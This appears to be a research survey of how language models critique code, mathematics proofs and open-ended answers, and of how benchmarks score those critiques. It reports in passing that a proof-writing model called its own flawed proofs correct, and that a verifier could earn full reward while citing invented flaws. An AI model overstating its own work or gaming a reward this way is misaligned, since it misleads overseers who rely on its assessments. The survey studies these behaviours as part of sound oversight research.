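# How well language models critique code, mathematics and open-ended answers: what the benchmarks show

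## What a critique is and how benchmarks score it

A critique is a language model's assessment of an answer, either its own (self-critique) or another model's (cross-critique). The shortest critique is a bare verdict, which says only whether an answer is right or wrong, or which of two answers is better. Some critiques give a score instead. Many also include a written critique that names and explains particular flaws, and this is the part that a person or another model can act on.

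Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, give an example from school arithmetic. Razors come four to a pack and cost $4 a pack, the second pack is free, and the customer has a $2 coupon. The task is to find the cost of each razor if she buys two packs. A model's answer was 75 cents, because it counted the price of both packs before subtracting the coupon. The critique explained that the second pack was free, so she paid $2 for eight razors, or 25 cents each, and ended with the verdict that the answer was incorrect. If a model then changes the answer to 25 cents, the new answer is a correction.

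People who rate model answers are one group that uses critiques. AI companies train their chat models partly on these people's judgements, and raters miss flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), raters at OpenAI found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had model-written critiques than when they worked unaided. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to comment on programs. Human contractors spent a median of around fifty minutes on each program and caught fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT did. Researchers call the supervision of systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors scalable oversight. It is less clear how much of this work has reached everyday practice, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate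 Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable-oversight protocol in production.

Training pipelines use critiques that people may never read. A generative reward model, for example, compares two answers, writes a critique and picks a winner, and developers use the picks to train another model. Models also critique and revise their own work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used critiques in both ways. They trained a verifier to critique mathematical proofs and used its scores to train a proof-writing model, which they also taught to critique its own drafts, in one experiment over as many as eight attempts. Before it was taught to do this, the proof-writer tended to declare its proofs correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws.

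### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

A task is verifiable if its answers can be checked for correctness without relying on opinion. A program can compare a number with the known result, run code against a test suite, or pass a formal proof through a proof checker. Open-ended tasks such as chat, summarising and fiction have many acceptable answers, and an answer can satisfy one part of a request while failing another, as *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out. To score these answers, developers often write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and have a model judge the answer on each one. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

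This matters a great deal when building a benchmark. Luo and colleagues could label a pool of 780,000 answers automatically because each could be checked against a known number, a set of tests or a multiple-choice key. The "true" verdict on a summary is the opinion of particular people, and people disagree. Saunders and colleagues found that raters agreed about 75% of the time when comparing summaries, and about as often when comparing critiques. They also doubted that an answer to the more subjective tasks could leave nothing to criticise, since raters want different things.

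However, a written critique is open-ended text even when it is about a mathematics answer or a program. A test suite can show that a program fails, but not whether a critique correctly explains why. So even in the domains where answers are easiest to check, a benchmark that scores the written critique needs people, a model judge or some indirect measure.

### Scoring a verdict

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. It misleads when right and wrong answers are unevenly mixed. If 90 answers in 100 are right, a critic that approves everything is 90% accurate and useless. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CriticBench*, therefore score how well a critic picks out the wrong answers:

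- Precision = wrong answers flagged ÷ all answers flagged
- Recall = wrong answers flagged ÷ all wrong answers
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the critic raises false alarms, and recall falls when it misses errors. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is closer to the lower one. A critic with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 gets an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.55.

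Right and wrong are poor categories for a story or a summary. There people usually give each answer a mark, say from 1 to 7, the critic does the same, and the benchmark reports the Spearman correlation between the two sets of marks. This measures whether the critic puts the answers in the same order as the people did. With n answers and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an answer's place in the human ranking and its place in the critic's. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something around 0. Suppose a critic ranks five summaries as people did, except that it swaps the bottom two. Then d is 1 for each of those two summaries, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Only the order counts, so a critic that marks everything two points too generously can still score 1.

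Pairwise accuracy is cruder. The critic sees two answers and picks one, and the score is the share of pairs on which its pick matches the human preference. Models can favour an answer because of its position, so a careful benchmark shows each pair twice, with the order swapped, and gives credit only when both picks are correct. A critic that always picks the first answer gets about 50% on randomly ordered pairs but zero under the swap, while one that picks at random gets 25% under the swap. With only two possible outcomes, a critic can often be right by luck. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *EnGRICH* that a generative reward model can pick the right answer from an unreliable critique, which training then reinforces.

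### Scoring a written critique and a correction

Shao and colleagues ran into the same problem with proofs. Their verifier gave each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score. It could therefore earn the full reward for a correct score even if the flaws it listed were invented. To fix this, they trained a model to give meta-feedback, a judgement of how good a critique is, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that judgement. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The size of the gain is uncertain because they measured it with the same meta-feedback model they had used in training. Still, critiques can apparently improve considerably without the scores becoming more accurate.

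A more direct method is to grade the written critique against a reference critique that people have checked. Planting flaws is a convenient way to get these references. In the CriticGPT work, contractors inserted a subtle bug into model-written code, described it, and were supposed to confirm that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three tries. Raters then judged on a seven-point scale whether a new critique had caught the bug. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed with each other more when they could see the bug's description. But planted bugs are harder to spot and on average more severe than the mistakes models make unprompted, so a critic's score on them doesn't directly show how well it would do on ordinary code. Saunders and colleagues had used a similar method with summaries, asking writers to produce misleading summaries and record the intended flaw. Raters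 found that flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with model critiques.

Recall measures whether a critique caught the planted flaw, and a critic can raise it by writing more. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were also more likely to contain invented flaws and nitpicks, so they had raters score those as well. Commercial tools show the same trade-off in *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which compares AI agents that comment on proposed changes to code. Two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code found 23–29% of the known issues, but only 7–8% of their comments matched one. OpenAI's Codex found 5% of the issues, and 28% of its comments matched one.

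Precision has no settled meaning here, because it depends on what happens to a comment that matches nothing in the reference. On one of the test sets in *PaperCritic* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, a comment counts as precise only if it matches an issue that a human reviewer raised. A correct and original objection therefore lowers the score. Li and colleagues lean the other way. They list the key points that a good critique should cover and count how many the critique matches (m), misses (u) or misstates (e):

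- Precision = m ÷ (m + e)
- Recall = m ÷ (m + u + e)

These formulas don't lower a critic's score for inventing a flaw about something outside the list. Two papers can both report "precision of critiques" using metrics that penalise nearly opposite habits.

The remaining approach is to let a model revise the answer and check whether the result is better. Accuracy after correction is the share of answers that are right after revision, and Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) use it in *RealCritic* to score the critique itself. Because revision can also spoil right answers, this total is best split into wrong answers fixed and right answers spoiled. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports both rates for competition mathematics. Training raised the share of wrong answers that the model fixed from 9.5% to 14.5% and cut the share of right answers that it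 spoiled from 15.8% to 1.4%, with most of the gain coming from the second change.

### One critic, several scores

In a hypothetical test, a critic reviews 100 answers, 50 of which are wrong. It flags 40, of which 30 are wrong, but identifies the real flaw in only 18 of those 30. A model then revises the answers using the critiques, correcting 20 wrong answers and making 5 correct ones wrong.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
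|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of verdicts | (30 + 40) ÷ 100 | 0.70 |
| Precision | 30 ÷ 40 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 30 ÷ 50 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35 | 0.67 |
| Flags that name the real flaw | 18 ÷ 40 | 0.45 |
| Wrong answers whose flaw the critic names | 18 ÷ 50 | 0.36 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 20 ÷ 50 | 0.40 |
| Right answers spoiled | 5 ÷ 50 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy after correction | (50 + 20 − 5) ÷ 100 | 0.65 |

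Both figures are correct, but the precision of 0.75 makes this critic look better than the 0.36 that measures how often it tells a programmer what is actually wrong.

A critic that flagged all 100 answers without reading them would also have an F1 of 0.67, from a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00, but its accuracy would be 0.50 instead of 0.70. So an F1 score means little without the share of wrong answers in the test set, which determines the F1 of a critic that flags everything.

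The revising model fixed 20 wrong answers, but the critic identified the real flaw in only 18. The revising model therefore fixed at least two without a correct diagnosis, presumably by solving the problems afresh. So accuracy after correction, which rises from 50% to 65%, depends on both the critic and the revising model.

In real systems too, more precise critique can go with fewer repairs. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two arrangements of gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 olympiad-style problems. In one, a dedicated reviewer passed comments to a solver. In the other, three peers discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it. The dedicated reviewer was more precise, at 0.861 against 0.644 for the peers. But when its critique was useful, the system changed its answer only 33.6% of the time, against 93.5% among the peers, and the rate of repairs guided by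 review was 0.051 against 0.286. The arrangements differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause, but it suggests that precision alone is a poor guide to how many problems get solved.

### Where the benchmarks came from

Saunders and colleagues tested whether models notice flaws that their critiques leave out. They trained each model to answer questions, judge whether an answer had flaws, write critiques and revise answers, then compared the first three skills on a common scale. To measure judging, the model writes two answers to a question and picks the one it prefers. Its score is how much better that answer is than an average one. To measure critiquing, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person rates the severity of each valid flaw, and the answer with the milder critique is chosen and scored in the same way. If the judging score is higher, the model is detecting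 something that its critiques don't mention.

Judging beat critiquing on summaries and on a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, while critiquing beat judging on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading comprehension. Part of the advantage for critiquing may come from the method, because a person checks each critique, so the model is penalized little for a low-confidence guess. The gap on summaries stayed about the same as models grew. But larger models got better at critiquing their own answers, and OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing.

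A year later, Luo and colleagues built CriticBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 items split equally among school mathematics, code completion and factual questions that invite common misconceptions. They deliberately chose convincing wrong answers, such as the most frequent wrong number or the faulty program that passed the most tests. Models had to write an analysis and then a verdict, but the benchmark scored only the verdict, on the assumption that a correct verdict usually follows from a sound analysis. PaLM-2-L, the strongest purely pretrained model they tested, got 54.14% of the verdicts right on code, where guessing gives about 50%. On the misconception questions, models of every size were near chance at critiquing their own answers. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a falsehood will also accept it when checking, but may catch a slip in arithmetic on a second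 look. The scores are for models from 2023, but this explanation may well apply to newer models because it concerns kinds of error.

A separate benchmark by Lin and colleagues, which covers five domains of reasoning, is also called CriticBench. CriticEval, which spans nine kinds of task, first appeared under the same name.

### Two questions about domains

Research on critique across domains has to settle which domains models critique better in, and whether skill at critiquing in one domain predicts skill in another. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. For example, suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on mathematics and 40, 50 and 60 on chat, on a common scale. All three critique chat worse than mathematics, but their mathematics scores perfectly predict their chat scores.

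Benchmarks in different domains rarely share a scale, though. An F1 of 0.67 on mathematics can't be compared directly with a Spearman correlation of 0.6 on summaries, because they measure different things and guessing produces different results under each. The difficulty of the flaws also matters. A critic will look better at code than at fiction if the code contains obvious bugs and the fiction contains subtle weaknesses. Comparisons between domains are most informative when both use the same kind of score and the test's builders have tried to match the difficulty of the flaws.

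"Predicts" also has two senses, which call for different experiments. The first is correlation across models. Researchers score many models in both domains and check whether the models that do well in one also do well in the other. Lin and colleagues found a similar correlation between abilities. Skill at answering, critiquing and correcting rose together, roughly in a straight line, across the models they tested. The second sense is transfer, in which training on one domain improves performance in another. To test for it, researchers might train a single model to critique code and measure it on chat before and after. CriticGPT's results suggest transfer. Its training as a critic centred on code, but it also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, and most of that data was unrelated to code. This counts as transfer only if CriticGPT did better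 than the same model did before the training on code.

Critique skill can easily correlate across domains without transferring between them. Larger models tend to be better at most things, so their rankings may agree across domains even if practice at critiquing proofs does not help a model critique stories. Transfer can also occur when the correlation is weak, for instance if developers who train hard on mathematics start from models that are poor at chat. Correlation matters mostly to someone choosing a critic, who would like to predict its skill at chat from an inexpensive mathematics test. Transfer matters to someone building a critic, because verifiable tasks supply training labels with almost no human work, while labels for open-ended tasks take hours of human reading.

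## The view that models critique best where answers can be verified

There are good reasons to expect models to critique code and mathematics better than chat or fiction. Whether a program works is a matter of fact, even if people disagree about how well it is written, and a single input will often expose an error. *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) shows a program that is supposed to find the number up to a given limit whose digits have the largest sum. It lowers the limit's first digit that isn't a 9 by one and turns every later digit into a 9. Given a limit of 521, it correctly returns 499. Given 199, it returns 99, whose digits add up to 18, although the digits of 199 itself add up to 19.

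Critics can check mathematics in a similar way. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a critique by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, of a solution with a step that relied on cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The model tried θ = 30°, found that cos 30° is √3/2 while cos 150° is −√3/2, and correctly identified that step as the first error. If a critic says that a short story's ending feels rushed, no calculation can settle whether it does.

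Verifiable tasks also make training data cheap, because developers can test any number of programs without paying anyone to read them. *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train a critic with only 1.7 billion parameters. The critic compares two programs, writes out its reasoning and picks one, without seeing the tests. On problems where some candidate programs passed and others failed, it chose a passing one 90.2% of the time, against 53.2% for random choice. Judging by the published percentages, only about 31 of the 131 test problems were of this mixed kind, so the 90.2% is a rough figure. Still, on the hard problems the critic matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger model from Anthropic, at 1/463 of the cost.

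Having plenty of labels wasn't enough, though, because most of the training data came from old problems that were easier than the test problems, and weaker models had written the candidate programs in it. Qin and colleagues used a small set of examples closer to the test conditions to learn how much weight to give each old example. This improved results on hard problems by 3.9 percentage points compared with mixing the two sets.

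### Critique across five kinds of reasoning

Lin and colleagues' CriticBench is the broadest comparison, with 3,825 answers to questions from 15 existing datasets. The questions cover mathematics, code, common sense, symbolic reasoning (such as working out dates) and algorithmic tasks (mostly counting objects in a list). Eight models from the LLaMA, Vicuna and GPT families wrote the answers. Lin and colleagues labelled each answer by comparing it with the known result, had GPT-4 check the label, and settled disagreements by hand. The extra check caught some answers that matched the known result only by luck. One solution calculated 120 minutes, which wasn't among the options, but still gave the letter of the correct option.

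The 17 models tested included two trained specifically as critics. GPT-4 did best, with an F1 of 86.04 when its prompt included worked examples. Guessing gives 50.80, and the 15 models without critic training averaged 50.65. About 52% of the answers were wrong, so a critic that flagged every answer as wrong would score 68.1. Only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 beat that, and GPT-3.5 did so with just one of three prompts. Some of the weaker models flagged very few answers. Vicuna-13b flagged 22% when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and under 5% when it also asked for an analysis.

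The share of wrong answers varied between domains, which makes the raw F1 scores hard to compare. The table therefore includes the scores a critic would get by flagging each answer on a coin flip and by flagging every answer.

| Domain | Answers | Share wrong | F1, coin flip | F1, flag everything | F1, average of 15 models | F1, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,304 | 66% | 57.1 | 79.9 | 48.3 | 92.6 |
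| Code | 464 | 63% | 55.7 | 77.2 | 49.2 | 91.4 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 646 | 35% | 40.8 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 90.8 |
| Commonsense | 1,129 | 44% | 46.8 | 61.1 | 54.1 | 71.6 |
| Algorithmic | 282 | 34% | 40.5 | 50.8 | 26.8 | 63.5 |

GPT-4's scores only partly fit the view. It scored highest in mathematics and code and about 20 points lower in commonsense, but it scored lowest of all in the algorithmic tasks, which a short script could check. One of these tasks is to repeat a phrase four times, dropping the words that start with a vowel on the odd repeats. Flagging every answer as wrong would earn a different score in each domain, because the share of wrong answers differs. A rough adjustment is to measure how much of the gap between that score and a perfect one GPT-4 closed. By this measure, the algorithmic tasks were about as hard for it as commonsense. It closed about 26% of the gap in the algorithmic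 tasks and 27% in commonsense, compared with 81% in symbolic reasoning, 63% in mathematics and 62% in code.

Lin and colleagues explain this by distinguishing tasks that depend on logic from tasks that depend on detail. That seems plausible, because a critic has to count in order to check a count. If models count badly, the existence of a definite right answer doesn't help them. How the domains rank also depends on the model. The average model did worse than chance on mathematics and code and better than chance on commonsense questions.

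Lin and colleagues also compared critiquing with answering. Models critiqued better than they answered in mathematics and code, but worse in the algorithmic tasks. However, the critiquing scores are F1 scores and the answering scores are percentages of correct answers, so they aren't on the same scale. In mathematics, a coin flip would get an F1 of 57.1, while the average model answered 35.1% of questions correctly. GPT-4's gap in mathematics, an F1 of 92.6 against 69.0% of questions answered correctly, is probably too large to be an artefact of the different scales. In the algorithmic tasks, GPT-4 critiqued worse than it answered, with an F1 of 63.5 against 94.7% of questions answered correctly.

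In the last part of the test, models revised each answer after critiquing it. In mathematics, where 33.5% of the original answers were right, Lin and colleagues found that revision helped only models that could answer more than about 41% of the questions themselves, although the small model Phi-2 gained 1.5 points with an accuracy of 33.5%. In code, revision helped whenever the model's own accuracy was higher than that of the original answers. They conclude that seeing a wrong answer easily misleads models in mathematics. GPT-4's results support this, since it got 63.6% of the mathematics questions right when revising other models' answers and 69.0% when starting afresh. Some of the loss came from misjudging which answers were wrong. Across all domains, GPT-4 reached 70.0% when it relied on its own critiques and 74.8% when it revised only the answers known to be wrong.

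All of these figures are for models from 2023 and early 2024, and GPT-4 has had many successors. The benchmark is therefore more useful for the pattern of its results than as a measure of what models can do today.

### Judging code

CodeJudge-Eval tests models on judging 1,860 programs, which 16 models wrote for 457 programming problems. Zhao and colleagues ran each program against a large set of tests to determine the correct label, but the critic sees only the problem and the program. In the easiest version, the critic chooses among three labels: correct, fails to compile, or wrong in some other way. The hardest version has nine labels, which distinguish wrong outputs from crashes and from programs that are too slow. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

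Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score at launch on the easiest version, 50.83, compared with 25.65 for random choice. On the hardest version, the best score fell to 19.05. Showing the model one worked example raised its score on the easiest version to 55.68 and raised OpenAI's GPT-4o from 38.16 to 52.52, so some of the difficulty was in understanding the task. Scoring by accuracy would have made the results look much better. GPT-4o chose the right label 84.3% of the time, but always answering "wrong in some other way" would have been right 81.2% of the time.

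The same models could often solve the problems themselves. GPT-4o wrote correct programs for 120 of them but accurately judged other models' programs for only 31 of those 120. The model that called the digit-sum program correct, for example, could write a working program for the same problem. This appears to be the reverse of what Lin and colleagues found for code, but the tests differ. CriticBench has models judge short functions as right or wrong, and its F1 scores have a high baseline. Correct programs make up only about a tenth of the CodeJudge-Eval set but carry a third of the weight in its easiest version.

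By 2026, models were much better at judging short programs. Qin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare candidate programs in pairs and choose one for each of 131 problems. The chosen program passed all the tests on 86.3% of the problems, compared with 76.0% for random choice. The highest possible score was 87.0%, because every candidate failed on the remaining problems, so Sonnet was about one problem short of perfect. Picking the better of two programs is easier than judging one alone, so this result isn't directly comparable with CodeJudge-Eval scores, but it suggests that the low scores of 2024 are out of date.

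Critics do less well when there is more to read. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, tested them on Terminal-Bench, where AI agents carry out long tasks on a command line. The critic, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw two records of an agent's work on the same task, one successful and one not, and scored both. An ordinary score from 1 to 20 often produced ties, so Kwok and colleagues used the probabilities that the model assigned to every possible score:

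expected score = Σ (probability of the score × the score)

If the model assigns 60% probability to a score of 15 and 40% to a score of 16, the run gets 15.4 instead of 15. Scoring this way raised the share of pairs the critic ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%, and judging on three separate criteria brought it to 78.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an old and fairly small model by then, so a stronger critic might do better.

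Kwok and colleagues give an example of a subtle error, in which two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other made a new database and never checked its query against the real one. Gemini's critique mentioned the difference, but in mild terms such as "slightly cleaner". When the researchers used their method to choose among several runs of each task, the chosen runs succeeded on 86.5% of tasks. In the pooled results of the whole leaderboard, at least one run succeeded on 98.9% of tasks. The two figures may not come from the same set of runs, but they suggest that better critics could still pick a successful run on a good number of the tasks this method missed.

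Code review is harder still, because a proposed change to a real project can touch many files, and whether it is a mistake may depend on code that the change leaves alone. The coding agents in *OpenCodeReview* found at most 29% of the known issues. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) adds the difficulty of several rounds of comments and revisions, during which models must find defects and track which ones the programmer has fixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the most balanced results, while Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 were cautious about reporting defects and missed many. Two existing code-review systems also had low recall, which the paper attributes to defects whose evidence builds up over the discussion and revisions.

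Human reviewers and many coding agents can run the code when they suspect a bug. CodeJudge-Eval doesn't allow this, because it is meant to measure how well models understand code without outside tools, and a critic that could run the tests would have little need to judge the program itself. Such benchmarks therefore leave out one of the main advantages of verifiable tasks, and a critic may do much better with tools than its score suggests.

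### Finding the first wrong step

In ProcessBench, the critic reads a mathematics solution divided into steps and must identify the first wrong step or say that there is none. The task stops at the first error because later steps are hard to label. If a solution gets x = 2 where it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still rest on the wrong value. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions, written by 12 open-weight models. The problems come from GSM8K (primary-school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad-level).

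Its score is also called F1, but the formula isn't the one in CriticBench:

F1 = 2 × a × b ÷ (a + b)

Here a is the share of flawed solutions for which the critic correctly identifies the faulty step, and b is the share of flawless solutions that it accepts. A critic that accepts every solution or objects to every solution scores 0.

The best score at launch was 87.9, by o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. GPT-4o fell from 79.2 on school arithmetic to about 52 on the olympiad-level problems, while o1-mini fell only from 93.2 to between 82 and 87. Reasoning at length seems to help most when the mathematics is hard, as one would expect if the critic has to work through each step itself. The scores are two years old and o1-mini's was already high, so current frontier models may well be near the top of the scale.

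The benchmark gives less support to the argument about plentiful training data. Zheng and colleagues had experts look for errors in solutions whose final answers were correct. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of these solutions in GSM8K, 18.8% in MATH, 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH. A correct final answer is therefore a poor label for the reasoning on harder problems, where critics need the most practice.

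This affects models that developers train to score each step. Automatic labels rate a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right final answer. Math-Shepherd, which learned from such labels, scored 31.5, while a model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels for each step scored 56.5. The two have different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on automatic step labels still got a very low F1 on ProcessBench, and the best overall result among the step-scoring models came from one with large amounts of additional step-by-step supervision. Good labels for the individual steps of an argument still seem to be expensive, while labels for final answers and test results cost almost nothing.

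Even experts can find it hard to locate an error. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics, but they hesitated so much over the harder problems that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions to consult. Three annotators checked each solution, and up to five did if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues dropped a solution if no three annotators gave the same answer, and they discarded about 30% in all, so the benchmark leaves out many of the cases that a critic would find hardest. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that they kept, the first three annotators agreed 47.8% of the time.

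### Grading proofs

A proof often has no final answer to check, so a reader has to follow the whole argument unless someone translates it into a formal language for a proof checker. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built IMO-GradingBench from 1,000 model-written proofs for 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. The critic sees the problem and the proof, and sorts the proof into one of four groups of roughly equal size: correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. OpenAI's o3 had the best result at launch, 54.0%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

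Results from 2026 look far better, but the task was easier. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) asked the critics only to pass or fail each proof and gave them a correct solution to compare it with. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human verdict 85.5% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reached 87.5% at about a hundredth of Opus's price, though it averaged 85.1% over four runs. The highest agreement on all 1,000 proofs was 87.9%, from a rule that passes a proof only if three inexpensive models all pass it. Failing every proof would give 65.9% agreement. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that the three-model rule passed.

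The reference solution probably accounts for much of the models' accuracy in judging proofs. Grayzel cites a 2026 study by Naik and colleagues in which inexpensive models were about 10% less accurate than frontier models when judging proofs without a reference. With a reference, that gap disappeared. Checking proofs against a known solution is useful for running a benchmark, but it doesn't help with a new theorem because nobody has the solution yet.

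Some graders also look more accurate than they are because researchers average their scores, which hides mistakes on single proofs. Luong and colleagues built an automatic grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to reference solutions and grading guidelines. Its average grades for 14 public models had a correlation with experts' average grades of 0.96 on 30 easier problems and 0.93 on 30 harder ones. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the harder problems was 0.87. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) likewise found that automatic grades were close to those of experts who graded blind. But Luong and colleagues report that their grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct proofs that used an unusual approach. They recommend using it alongside human graders.

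Almost-correct proofs are particularly hard for models to grade. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the same grader gave full marks to 98 proofs that the experts considered almost correct, and marked another 27 as incorrect. An AI system automatically designed a replacement grader, which gave full marks to 70 almost-correct proofs and was 4.06 percentage points more accurate overall, but its recognition rate for fully correct proofs was 6 percentage points lower.

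The most direct test of subtle errors is in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, by Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026). They planted flaws in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad, such as a lemma used without justification, each chosen to lower the score by a particular number of points. Two people independently graded the resulting 48 proofs. Their grades were identical for 58% of the proofs and within one point for 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.76. None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the human grades that well.

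The set is small, and flaws hidden in an otherwise perfect proof are probably harder to find than a model's own mistakes, as they were in the CriticGPT experiments with code. But the result dates from October 2026, so older, weaker models don't explain it. A different procedure, from Ospanov and colleagues, did help. The model wrote a defence of every grade from 0 to 7, then judged the defences over several rounds, returning to the grades that looked most promising or that it had examined least. This raised kappa by 26.4% over the best earlier grader.

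In research mathematics, it is less clear that an error is a definite fact. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which tests proofs at research level, pairs of human graders gave the same overall grade on a scale from 0 to 3 in only 56.2% of cases, though they were within one point in 89.6%. How much a gap matters and how much an author may leave to the reader are partly questions of judgement, even if each step presumably either follows or doesn't. Length also makes it harder to say what counts as finding the error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) asks models to locate known errors in research papers and gives credit for any location inside the flawed theorem or its proof, so a model can get credit without pointing to the faulty line.

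### Does verifiability explain the scores?

CriticBench can't show that models critique verifiable tasks better than open-ended answers, because all five of its domains have reference answers. Its commonsense questions are perhaps the closest to everyday conversation, but their answers are facts, such as which actress voices a video game character. GPT-4 may score lower on them only because a model can't reason its way to a fact it doesn't know. CodeJudge-Eval, ProcessBench and the proof benchmarks can't support the comparison either, because each covers a single domain.

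Critique scores also vary widely within a domain. On ProcessBench, GPT-4o scored nearly 28 points higher on school arithmetic than on OlympiadBench. A comparison between critiques of mathematics and critiques of summaries could therefore favor either one, depending on which math problems it used.

Critics would also score higher on mathematics even if they were no better at it, because a critic's score on an open-ended task is its agreement with people, and people disagree with one another. Suppose one of two summaries is better and each rater independently picks it 85% of the time. Two raters then agree in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases, which is close to the 75% that Saunders and colleagues observed when raters compared summaries. A critic that is right 90% of the time will agree with one of these raters in 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% of cases. On a mathematics benchmark with reliable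 labels, an equally good critic scores 90%. Real raters don't make independent errors, and often neither summary is simply better, but the labels alone could produce a gap of this size.

The same problem affects benchmarks that do cover both kinds of task. CriticEval reports closer agreement on meta-feedback for mathematics and code than for other tasks. This supports the view, but cleaner human labels in those two domains could also produce the pattern.

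## The view that models critique open-ended answers better than mathematics and code

*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on nine tasks. On most of its measures, the models did worse with mathematics and code than with chat, summaries and translations. They wrote worse critiques, their scores for single answers agreed less with people's, and they picked the better of two answers less often. Their meta-feedback scores, however, were higher for mathematics and code.

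The view is plausible because flaws in an open-ended answer can be easier to spot than bugs in code. One of the benchmark's questions is how to make escargot, and a small model answered by explaining how to keep snails in the fridge overnight. A critic only has to notice that the recipe involves no cooking. The digit-sum program from CodeJudge-Eval gives the right answer for 521 and the wrong one for 199. Such a bug can be easy to prove once found, but to find it a critic has to work out what the program does with an input that nobody has mentioned.

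### One protocol for nine tasks

Lan and colleagues took about 100 questions for each of nine tasks from existing test sets. Five of the tasks are translation, general chat, question answering, summarising and harmlessness (replying safely in conversations about harmful subjects). The other four are mathematics solved in words, mathematics solved by writing a program, code shown with the results of running it, and code shown without them.

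The models that wrote the answers ranged in strength from the small open model InternLM-7B to GPT-4. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 7, people checked and adjusted the scores, and the researchers chose a poor, a middling and a good answer to each question. They added correct answers for every task except code with execution results, because the results would reveal the quality of the answer.

This benchmark tests critics on four tasks: critiquing and scoring single answers, comparing pairs of answers, revising answers, and giving meta-feedback on other models' critiques. It has 3,608 items that test what critics write and another 2,892 that test their scores and choices. GPT-4 marks each written critique from 1 to 10 after comparing it with a reference critique, which counts as an 8. Critics' scores are measured by their Spearman correlation with human marks, multiplied by 100. For pairwise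 accuracy, a comparison counts as correct only if the critic picks the better answer in both orders.

| Task | Written critique | Correlation of scores | Pairwise accuracy | Meta-feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4.43 | 31.14 | 18.28 | −2.93 |
| Chat | 5.09 | 20.60 | 32.60 | 1.80 |
| Question answering | 5.20 | 30.75 | 27.67 | 13.50 |
| Summarising | 4.76 | 28.93 | 37.12 | 0.54 |
| Harmlessness | 5.12 | 25.04 | 19.35 | 2.71 |
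| **Average of these five** | 4.92 | 27.29 | 27.00 | 3.12 |
| Mathematics in words | 3.55 | 22.56 | 12.42 | 19.63 |
| Mathematics by program | 3.35 | 27.80 | 14.98 | 22.73 |
| Code with results | 3.07 | 13.38 | 7.72 | 25.50 |
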